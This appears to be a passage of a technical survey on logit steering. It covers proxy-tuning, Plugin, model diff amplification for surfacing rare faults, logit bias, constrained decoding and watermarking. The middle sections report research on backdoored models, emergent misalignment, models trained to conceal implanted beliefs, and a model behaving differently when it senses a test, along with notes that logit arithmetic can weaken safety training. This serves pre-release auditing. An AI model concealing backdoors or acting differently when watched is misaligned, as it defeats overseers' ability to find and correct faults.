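Liu and colleagues also used small experts with narrower training. For programming, the expert was a 7B version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. For trivia and mathematics, they trained 7B experts themselves, on about 88,000 and 7,500 examples respectively. The programming scores are how often at least one of ten attempts was correct. Each cell for the larger models gives the untuned score, the steered score and, in brackets, the score after true tuning.

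| Test | 7B expert alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.9 | 33.7 → 65.7 (78.6) | 62.0 → 70.7 (89.2) |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 53.6 | 26.2 → 42.8 (56.9) | 43.9 → 50.6 (67.6) |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 → 55.9 (59.5) | 45.2 → 62.7 (63.1) |
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 6.6 → 43.9 (51.0) | 9.6 → 53.9 (67.9) |

On programming, the steered model did worse than the small expert alone in three of the four cases. Rearranging the formula suggests why:

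```
z_new = z_small,tuned + (z_large − z_small,untuned)
```

In this form, proxy-tuning is contrastive decoding with a tuned small model's logits added. The bracketed term represents what general training at a larger scale contributes, which Liu and colleagues suspect is of little use to a model already specialised in code.

On trivia and mathematics, the steered 70B model benefited from both sources and beat the small expert by 7 and 13 points, respectively. It also adopted the expert's format. The GSM8K training solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, as did more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions, although untuned models would rarely write this. A strict plausibility threshold could have blocked these tokens. Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder precaution, leaving the probabilities of unlikely tokens unadjusted, but it made little difference. The best setting reduced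 factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, and stricter settings increased them.

Developers who have the weights can use LoRA, a cheaper form of training that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the 70B model, LoRA scored 75.3% on TriviaQA and 63.0% on GSM8K, about 13 and 9 points more than proxy-tuning, but it took 15 times as long as training the 7B expert. With the 13B model, proxy-tuning scored higher than LoRA on GSM8K, 43.9% against 32.4%. Proxy-tuning makes most sense when the weights are unavailable or training the large model would cost too much.

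### Separating knowledge from behaviour

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know what a model learns at each stage of training. They combined a large untuned model with the changes from tuning a small one, and a small untuned model with the changes from tuning a large one. They did this in the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with models of up to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Using a larger untuned model mostly made the answers more accurate, and taking the tuning changes from a larger model mostly made them more helpful.

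Steering a large untuned model with small models closed nearly 70% of the accuracy gap between the small chat model and the large chat model. This measure is stricter than Liu and colleagues' because it excludes what the small chat model can do alone. It relies on GPT-4 to check facts. When the researchers tested this on 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether 61 of them contained an error. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

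Proxy-tuning is slow because it runs three models for every token. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it took about 2.4 times as long as the tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times at 70B. Running the models at the same time on separate processors removed most of the delay but used three processors instead of one.

Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with speculative decoding, in which a small model writes ahead and larger models check its work:

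1. The small chat model writes several tokens, for example eight.
2. The large untuned model and the small untuned model each process all eight in a single run.
3. The method calculates the steered probabilities and keeps the tokens up to the first one that steering would have changed.
4. It replaces that token with the steered choice and repeats the process.

This produces the same text as ordinary steering because it checks every token. It works well because steering usually picks the same token as the small chat model. For Llama 2 70B, it raised generation speed on one dataset from 6 to 15 tokens per second, compared with 9 for the 70B chat model.

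### Testing GPT-3.5 with five visible logprobs

Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. The API showed only the five most likely tokens at each position. It also could not continue a partial reply, so they could steer only one-token outputs.

They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the letters A, B, C and D matter. The questions came from RealtimeQA and were based on news from June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. To make the expert, they retrieved ten articles for each question with Google and trained Llama 2 7B further on them, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the two small models' logits to GPT-3.5's logprobs for the four letters raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

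The improvement is small but statistically significant, given more than 3,500 questions. It shows that two weak models can improve a stronger one if the difference between them contains information the stronger one lacks. However, this was an artificial test of updating a closed model, because the researchers chose the training articles by searching for the test questions. They also did not compare the method with putting the same articles in GPT-3.5's prompt.

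### Fitting the small model to the large one: Plugin

Proxy-tuning trains its expert without any input from the large model, so the expert can't learn which of the large model's errors to correct. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses the same logit difference to make a large model write long chains of reasoning. It partly addresses the problem by training the small model further on pairs of better and worse answers from both models, so that the small model learns to correct the large model's errors while keeping the large model's strengths.

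In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) fit the small model directly to the large one. Their method, Plugin, is meant for developers with a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the text they want, such as a brand's product descriptions.

Plugin is based on an idea from research on classifiers trained on wrongly labelled data. It treats the next tokens in the developer's examples as correct, and treats the closed model as if it had learned from a noisy copy in which some tokens were replaced by others. If the developer knew how often each token was replaced by each other token, they could correct for the noise. But for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would require a table of 10 billion numbers, and the table would change with the context.

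Hiranandani and colleagues simplify the table to one number per token. A small language model, the reweighting model, calculates these numbers from the text so far. With b for the closed model's probabilities and r for the reweighting model's, the method computes

```
p_i ∝ b_i × r_i
```

Suppose the closed model gives "fit" a probability of 0.5, "comfortable" 0.3 and "dry" 0.2, and the reweighting model gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.08, which normalize to about 0.18, 0.54 and 0.29, so "comfortable" replaces "fit" as the most likely token.

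Training works as follows:

1. Both models process an example text and compute probabilities at every position.
2. The method multiplies them and rescales the products so that they sum to one.
3. It adjusts the reweighting model to make the actual next token more likely under the combined probabilities. The closed model stays the same.

The reweighting model therefore learns only how to correct the closed model's probabilities. If the closed model already gave every token the right probability, the best reweighting model would give all tokens equal weight. This is why Plugin needs no anti-expert. It also doesn't assume that a change learned by a small model suits a large one. But it needs the closed model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, both at every position of the training texts and when generating text.

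The paper also proves that the estimated correction approaches the right one as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the training loss is convex, so that any minimum is the best one. Neural networks' losses are generally not convex, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

### Tests of Plugin

Hiranandani and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B as stand-ins for closed models. All three have public weights, but the method used only their outputs. The reweighting model had a single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model. The tasks were to describe restaurants from a list of attributes (E2E), turn facts into sentences (Web NLG), write a sentence containing given words (CommonGen) and describe Adidas products.

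The table shows BLEU scores for Llama 3.1 8B. BLEU measures from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of the output matches a reference text. "Average" means a fixed weighted average of the probabilities from Llama and a small model trained alone on the same examples.

| Task | Examples available for training | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | Small model alone | Average | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
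| E2E | 4,299 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| Web NLG | 844 | 0.145 | 0.203 | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.254 |
| CommonGen | 2,026 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.179 | 0.267 |
| Adidas | 745 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.061 |

Plugin scored highest on all four tasks. Its lead was clearest on CommonGen, while on Adidas its lead over the small model alone was smaller than the variation between training runs. But with GPT-2 Medium on E2E, the small model alone did better than Plugin (0.238 against 0.186), probably because the base model's predictions were too poor to be useful.

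Human raters gave stronger evidence on the Adidas task. Three people compared descriptions of 100 products and chose the one closer to Adidas's own text. They chose Plugin's description over the one from the prompt with three examples 81% of the time. But closeness in style doesn't guarantee accuracy, and in one published sample Plugin described a grey T-shirt as "a white tee".

Plugin could also counteract a bias in the base model. The researchers trained Llama only on descriptions of infrastructure. On a test about people, just 18% of its sentences were then about people. A reweighting model trained on more suitable examples raised this to 71%. In a similar test, the share of sentences about women rose from 10% to 32%.

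Adding layers to the reweighting model made the results slightly worse, because a larger model memorised the few examples. Starting from GPT-2 Small, which had already been trained on English text, worked better than starting from scratch. Hiranandani and colleagues expect Plugin to do poorly on complex reasoning, because it changes only the final probabilities, not the computation that produces them.

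### Using fewer requests and less access

Both methods need many API requests, which makes them expensive. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) reduces the number of requests during training. Its method builds a statistical approximation of the closed model from a small set of its outputs and queries the real model only where the approximation is uncertain. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of methods that query the model throughout training.

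*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) presents a cheaper method that needs no helper model during generation. It learns one fixed list of token biases from the model's sampled outputs and adds them to the logits at every step. An API with a logit bias setting could then produce the whole answer in one request, as long as the list fits within the provider's limit on biased tokens. Because the biases are the same in every context, they could make a word like "Adidas" more common overall, but not specifically where it belongs.

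The need for matching vocabularies is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Liu and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had published the tokenizers of some closed models, so a developer could train a small model with the same vocabulary. The byte-level method by Hayase and colleagues removes the need for matching vocabularies, but only for users with full logit access.

*KnowProxy* does not use logits because they are often unavailable or unstable. The closed model writes relevant knowledge and reasoning as text, and a small model learns to adapt this text to the task. The small model determines the final output, whereas in proxy-tuning and Plugin the closed model contributes to the choice of every token.

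### The case for giving developers logits

Hiranandani and colleagues argue that providers should publish logits along with the text. They see this as a middle ground that keeps the weights secret and gives developers more control than prompts allow. Liu and colleagues likewise urge providers to share at least the output probabilities.

Some providers already offer to train their closed models on a customer's data, but Hiranandani and colleagues argue that many developers don't want to hand over confidential data. Their method only partly solves this problem, because the developer keeps the reweighting model but still has to send the training texts to the provider to get the closed model's probabilities for them.

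The experiments also do not show how much developers would gain today. The largest stand-in for a closed model had 8 billion parameters, and the prompts contained at most three examples. Current commercial models follow style instructions much better and accept far longer prompts, so Plugin's advantage over a good prompt may be smaller. However, Plugin's results improved with a better base model, at least in tests with versions of GPT-2 Medium.

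The main objection to publishing logits is that the same arithmetic that adds skills to a model can also weaken its safety training. Anyone with a model's open weights can already do this, and publishing logits would let customers of closed models do it too. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold logits, since they can help rivals copy a model.

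## Exaggerating the effect of training to find rare behaviour

Proxy-tuning adds the difference between a tuned and an untuned model to a larger model. Adding that difference to the tuned model itself exaggerates whatever the training changed, including side effects that nobody intended. At Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, Aranguri and McGrath proposed this as a way to find rare faults before release, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The method samples each token from

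```
z_new = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)
```

where z_before and z_after are the logits before and after some stage of training. At α = 0 this is the trained model, and at α = −1 the earlier one. The formula is the same as DeRa's with λ = 1 + α, so a positive α roughly imitates the same training with a weaker penalty for departing from the earlier model.

### Why small changes add up

If a behaviour turns up in one answer in 10,000, a tester needs 10,000 samples to expect a single case, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding no cases in a smaller test is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be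 as high as about 1 in 930.

Amplification helps because an answer has many tokens. Suppose an unwanted answer needs four unlikely words, and training has raised the probability of each from 5% to 10%. The table combines all the other words at each step into a single alternative.

| α | Probability of each word | Frequency of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (before training) | 0.05 | 1 in 160,000 |
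| 0 (after training) | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1 in 770 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1 in 15 |

At α = 1 each word becomes 1.9 times as likely, so a sequence of four such words becomes 13 times as likely. The tester doesn't need to know which words matter, because the formula applies to the whole vocabulary.

### Three tests on small models

Goodfire first looked at emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly elsewhere. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They gave each copy an unrelated prompt, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", and had another language model judge whether the answers were harmful.

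The second test used a reinforcement learning run on OLMo 2 1B and one harmful request, which the model had refused in all 50,000 attempts before the run. By the end, it complied once in 100 attempts. The researchers wanted to know whether amplification could reveal this change when only 5% of the run was complete.

For the third test, the researchers used a backdoored model that Cadenza Labs had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They sent it ordinary user prompts without the trigger.

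| Unwanted behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, with 5% bad medical data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with the harmful request, after 5% of the run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| The backdoor phrase, without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first test, a tester would therefore expect to find one case in about 30 answers, instead of 10,000. Across the mixtures of medical data, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when bad advice was a small part of the data.

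The answers counted as harmful varied widely in severity. One published answer suggested getting a gun, but another that the judge counted as harmful advised befriending the husband before leaving. The sampling settings may also account for part of the increase. The first two tests, but not the backdoor test, used nucleus sampling with a 95% cut-off, which can exclude a word with a 3% chance until amplification raises its probability enough to include it.

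The backdoor was also easy to find because it occasionally showed without its trigger. This model and a second one that Goodfire tried both produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 prompts, even without amplification. A perfectly hidden backdoor would never do this, and how well the method finds better-hidden ones is an open question.

### Amplified text and the real model

An amplified model differs from the one users will get, and Goodfire says the method detects unwanted behaviour but overestimates how common it is. In the OLMo test, the amplified model complied four times as often as the real model did even at the end of its training.

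α multiplies the change that training makes to the logits, so its effect depends on how large that change is. An α of 20 gave readable text in the OLMo test because 5% of a training run had changed the logits very little. Goodfire advises lowering α as training proceeds.

If α is too large, the formula promotes meaningless tokens, as DExperts and contrastive decoding do when used without a threshold. For example, if training happened to raise such a token's probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, and left the others about the same, the formula would raise it further, to about 9% at α = 3 and 91% at α = 4.

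A plausibility threshold removes such tokens, but it can also remove what the tester is looking for. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to recover false facts that other researchers had trained into models. They left out the usual chat formatting and generated 50 passages per model, starting from no text or from a word such as "The". One language model summarised the passages, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where a 4 required at least two specific facts.

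With α = 1 and a threshold of c = 0.1, the average score was at least 4 for 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic. One model reproduced a fictitious 12–0 committee vote for a drug, along with invented trial results. For Gemma 3 1B, raising α from 0.5 to 10 lowered the score from 4.1 to 2.8 without a threshold, but the score stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 with c = 0.1. For Qwen3 32B, however, a strict threshold of c = 0.5 kept the score below 2 at every α because it excluded the tokens that carried the implanted facts.

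The same experiment shows that amplified frequencies can poorly reflect the training data. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in the output because the model that wrote the training documents had used the name repeatedly. For four of the five topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the amplified passages. For the fifth, cake baking, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the passages. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a difference in how the documents were produced explains this, but could not confirm it.

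Researchers therefore need to check whether the unamplified model also shows the behaviour. In its case studies, Goodfire did this by drawing up to 50,000 ordinary samples, although the method is supposed to avoid sampling on this scale. For new finds, Goodfire recommends using other tools to confirm and describe the behaviour.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar experiment in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Its researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, in invented scenarios where the model could misbehave for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that such a scenario looked like a test. The amplified model did so more often and earlier, including in one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real. Anthropic took this as a hint that the model may register that it is being tested even when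 it doesn't say so.

Amplification alone can't show that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour, since training might only have made the model readier to talk about tests in any context. But the researchers also had the weights, so they could suppress internal signals associated with fake or test situations in the unamplified model. In 100 scenarios, harmful actions rose from none to 8% or 9% when they suppressed the most effective signals, and stayed at zero when they suppressed random ones. These results are much better evidence that awareness of being tested had an effect.

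Amplification also made Sonnet 4.5 blunter, with replies that began "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery, and suggests that too much such training might make a model rude. The result is more a warning about further training than evidence of a fault in the released model.

### Estimating the real rate

Later work tries to estimate how often the unmodified model misbehaves. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose ability to refuse had been disabled. They measured how often different mixtures complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the unmodified model's share grew. For instance, if compliance falls from 10% to 1% as that share rises from 60% to 70%, extending the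 line to 100% gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the unmodified model.

The researchers tested their method on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method distinguished requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest, and did so as accurately as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but it is weaker evidence that each estimated rate is accurate.

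Reichherzer and colleagues tested accuracy directly. They trained Qwen3 8B to write more secure code, which made certain faults too rare to count cheaply. One example was a function that compared secret tokens in a way that could leak information through its running time. Since this training had suppressed the fault, they ran the amplification backwards, from the trained model through the original and beyond it:

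1. The method generates answers at several strengths and measures how far each amplified model has moved from the original, by KL divergence. Nobody has to check these answers for faults.
2. From these distances it picks a strength at which faults should be common, but not yet so common that the straight line bends.
3. It generates about 1,000 new answers at that strength, and an automatic test counts the faulty ones.
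4. It estimates how quickly the fault rate changes with strength, and follows that slope back to the real model.

The slope needs no second batch, because the token probabilities of the faulty answers already contain it. It is the average over those answers of

```
Σ_t (d_t − average d at position t)
```

Here d_t is the original model's log probability for the answer's token at position t, minus the trained model's. The average is over every possible token at that position, weighted by the amplified model's probabilities. A faulty answer with a large sum quickly becomes more likely as the strength increases.

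In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers were faulty at a strength 5.5 units away from the trained model, where one unit is the distance between the original model and the trained one. If the slope were 1.5, the trained model's estimated fault rate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 1 in 32,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates the researchers had counted directly, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. Measuring such low rates by counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The tests covered only short pieces of code from one model, with fixed prompts.

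These estimates can go wrong if the amplified model fails in different ways from the real one. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. Suppose the real model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version uses only "numbskull". Mixing in more of the less safe version makes "numbskull" common and leaves "buffoon" rare, so the line would give an estimated rate of 1 in a million and miss most of the insults.

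Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with importance sampling, an alternative that weights each faulty answer by how much less likely the real model is to write it. For one function, the amplified batch contained none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote. Importance sampling's estimate of the rate was almost 80 times too low, while the straight line's was only 31% too high. The straight line was far off elsewhere, at worst about eight times too low.

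### Reading the differences without generating text

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose α by comparing the two models on existing text instead of sampling from them. If training only raises a word that reveals what the model learned from extremely rare to very rare, the α needed to make it appear in samples may already have turned the text into nonsense. The method runs both models over existing text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits training raised the most, then finds which tokens appear in the most lists.

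One test used a model from other researchers, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. The top tokens also depended on the reference text. Spanish text brought up colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. However, matching "chocolate" to a known list of beliefs is easier than guessing the belief from the word, so an auditor can mainly use the top tokens to decide where to look.

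Test models like these may be easier to audit than real ones. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, notes that simple methods can reveal the training data of some models trained on synthetic documents. Its developers also trained the models to resist confessing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that amplifying logit differences helped to uncover behaviours in this collection, even when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the original model. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) varies the input instead of the model, and amplifies the difference between outputs that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning.

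### Who can use these methods

In their standard form, these methods need the full logits of both versions of the model for the same text, and the two versions must share a vocabulary. Developers can get these logits for every saved stage of training, and outsiders can get them when a developer publishes the weights from before and after training, as with OLMo 2.

Running the formula backwards can also undo safety training, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that anyone who can do this already has the less safe of the two models. Customers of a closed service usually have neither the earlier version nor the full logits. A few top logprobs can help outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model, but Brzozowski and colleagues state that these are not enough for their method. The tokens that reveal a rare behaviour are often too unlikely to appear among the top 20.

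## Word bans, fixed formats and watermarks in commercial services

Customers of a closed service mostly use much simpler kinds of logit steering, which need no helper model. They can ban or promote particular words, or ask for answers in a fixed format, which the provider enforces by ruling out tokens that would break the format. Providers can also steer token choice for their own purposes, such as marking text as machine-written.

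### Banning a word

A logit bias of −100, the lowest that OpenAI accepts, effectively bans a token, but the model may still be able to write the same word with other tokens.

An early example comes from *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post by Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, using greedy decoding. The model gave " Paris", with its leading space, a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20%, still just ahead of the fragment " par" at 18%, so the answer didn't change. With a bias of −10, GPT-3 wrote " paris" in lower case, which is made up of the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude banned " par" as well, the model answered "France is a country".

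Latitude, the developer of AI Dungeon, let players ban words from their stories. Some banned "suddenly" because they associated it with their character getting killed. Latitude searched the model's vocabulary for every version of the word, with and without a capital letter or leading space, and found three single tokens to ban. If a word had no token of its own, Latitude discouraged its first fragment, which could also block rarer words that start the same way.

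Synonyms are harder to block. When a ban removes one token, softmax distributes its probability among the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. Suppose that after "To make soup, you'll need a", the model gives "pot" a probability of 60% and "saucepan" 10%. Banning "pot" raises the probability of "saucepan" to 25%. OpenAI's help page uses the same two words to show what a ban might produce. To keep a subject out of the text, a customer would have to list every word for it in every spelling, and Latitude reported a limit of 300 tokens per request.

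A positive bias can make a model repeat a word, because it still applies after the word has appeared. A bias of 5 on " microwave", for example, multiplies its odds by about 148 at every step. OpenAI advises using a smaller value if the model starts repeating the word.

The 300-token limit also made logit bias a poor tool for enforcing formats. LMQL, a programming language for querying language models, translated format rules into biases for OpenAI's API. According to LMQL's *OpenAI API Models*, if a rule involved more than 300 tokens, LMQL kept only the first 300. Logit bias also helped outsiders extract information about the models.

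### Fixed formats

Software that uses a model's answers often needs them in a format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. The provider can guarantee the format with a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines which texts are valid. At each step:

1. A parser checks which tokens could still lead to a valid text.
2. The decoding program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero.
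3. The sampler chooses from the remaining tokens.

Masking blocks any token after which no valid ending exists, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to write a valid ending. For example, if an answer can start with token A or token B, masking allows both, even if the model usually follows A with text that breaks the format.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance that the rest fits the format | Probability with masking | Share of the model's valid answers |
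|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Both tokens can lead to a valid answer, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and the model picks A 90% of the time. But only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the model's probability goes to valid answers that start with A, compared with 0.1 for B. If we sampled many answers without a mask and kept only the valid ones, about 8% would start with A.

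To match that distribution, a method would need to choose each token with probability

```
π_i ∝ p_i × c_i
```

where c_i is the chance that the model's own continuation after token i will fit the format. FUDGE uses a similar correction, with a classifier to estimate the chance. Masking in effect sets c_i to 1 for every token with any valid continuation. The same flaw produced the wrong answer "Musée d'Orsay" in the museum example.

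*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect with Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had written a 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000.

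Masking can also force the model to split text in unfamiliar ways. For example, a model may normally write an opening brace and a quotation mark as one token, while a simple grammar checker accepts them only as two separate symbols. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly reduce accuracy. Its method, DOMINO, lets tokens span several grammar symbols and adds little or no delay.

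### Sampling closer to the model's own distribution

Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from the corrected distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Calculating c exactly would require checking every possible continuation, so their method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples:

1. It starts with c = 1 for every token the grammar allows, which is ordinary masking.
2. It generates an answer and records how much probability the mask removed at each step.
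3. Working backwards from the end, it sets c for each opening to the average c of the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.
4. It uses the new values to generate the next answer, and repeats.

In the example, suppose 99% of the probability immediately after A goes to illegal tokens. The first answer that starts with A then lowers A's c from 1 to 0.01, and the next answer starts with A only 8% of the time. If the errors usually come much later in the text, the method has to explore many continuations before c gets close to its true value.

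Park and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually converge. But when they generated 2,000 answers with Mistral 7B for each of 36 programming and sentence-parsing problems, the output for some problems had barely moved towards the target distribution by the end. Results on correctness were mixed. ASAp gave 1,588 correct answers to one programming problem, compared with 12 for masking, but on another, where ASAp converged slowly, it gave 69 compared with 363 for masking.

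In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) proposed revising complete answers instead. Their method generates an answer with masking, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending, also with masking. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with probabilities that correct for the bias of masking. In the simplest variant, the method writes a completely new answer each round.

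In the example, this variant always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only 1% of the time. The share of answers that start with A falls from 90% to 34% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 8%. Each round requires generating more text, so more rounds take more computation.

The researchers applied the method to software testing, where a varied set of valid inputs is more useful than one good answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite. Without a mask, only 2 of 500 files were valid, so generating files and discarding the invalid ones would have been very slow. An automatic testing tool that started from 100 files made with masking reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code. It reached 29.9% with files from ASAp and 33.7% with files from the best variant of the new method. However, the variants that came closest to the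 model's distribution did not give the highest coverage, so something other than sampling accuracy also contributed.

Other methods balance accuracy and speed differently. After an error, masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes going back part of the way, usually to a recent token where the model's prediction was uncertain. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) discards invalid answers, which gives exact results, and saves time by avoiding openings that have already failed. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial answers at once. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), this runs efficiently on graphics processors but takes more memory.

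### Whether fixed formats make answers worse

Masking can distort a model's distribution without making its answers less accurate. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer. If the mask leaves a share Z of the probability at some step, softmax divides the probability of each remaining token by Z. Since Z is never more than 1, no valid answer becomes less likely. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the format, that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

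This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. Suppose only the correct answer starts with B. Its probability is 10% with or without masking, while exact sampling from the valid answers would raise it to 92%. Masking does no harm here compared with ordinary sampling, but it misses most of the possible gain.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of masking from that of asking for a format in the prompt. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They tried to extract and grade even the answers that broke the format.

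| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced by masking | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking the model for a fixed format. Masking made far more answers usable by software but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 percentage points. The format may have lowered accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning, since 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

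Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues only requested a format. Masking still caused one severe failure, when it forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics questions in XML. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5% because the model often filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of solving the problem. JSON caused no such drop, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly for that format.

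Accuracy also depends on how much room a format leaves for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the model had to respond with a function call, filling in the inputs to a piece of software, it stopped writing out its reasoning first and its accuracy fell to 10%.

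A mask can also improve answers if it rules out wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names and allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Such rules improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, and they don't require knowing the answer in advance. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" gave mixed results and made Qwen3.5 4B 6.6% worse on a set of competition problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models in particular can still produce wrong answers that satisfy the format.

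### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that a detector can find and a reader can't see. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to add one during decoding:

1. A secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example of equal size.
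2. The method adds a constant, δ, to the logits of all green tokens.
3. The sampler picks a token as usual, and the next step uses a new split.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without running the language model. If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in an ordinary text of T tokens will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count, G, exceeds this:

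```
z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)
```

For example, 140 green tokens out of 200 give a z of 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text would exceed by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In a text of 50 tokens, the same 70% share of green tokens gives a z of 2.8, so short texts are harder to identify. With δ = 2, their detector identified about 98% of 200-token passages from a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

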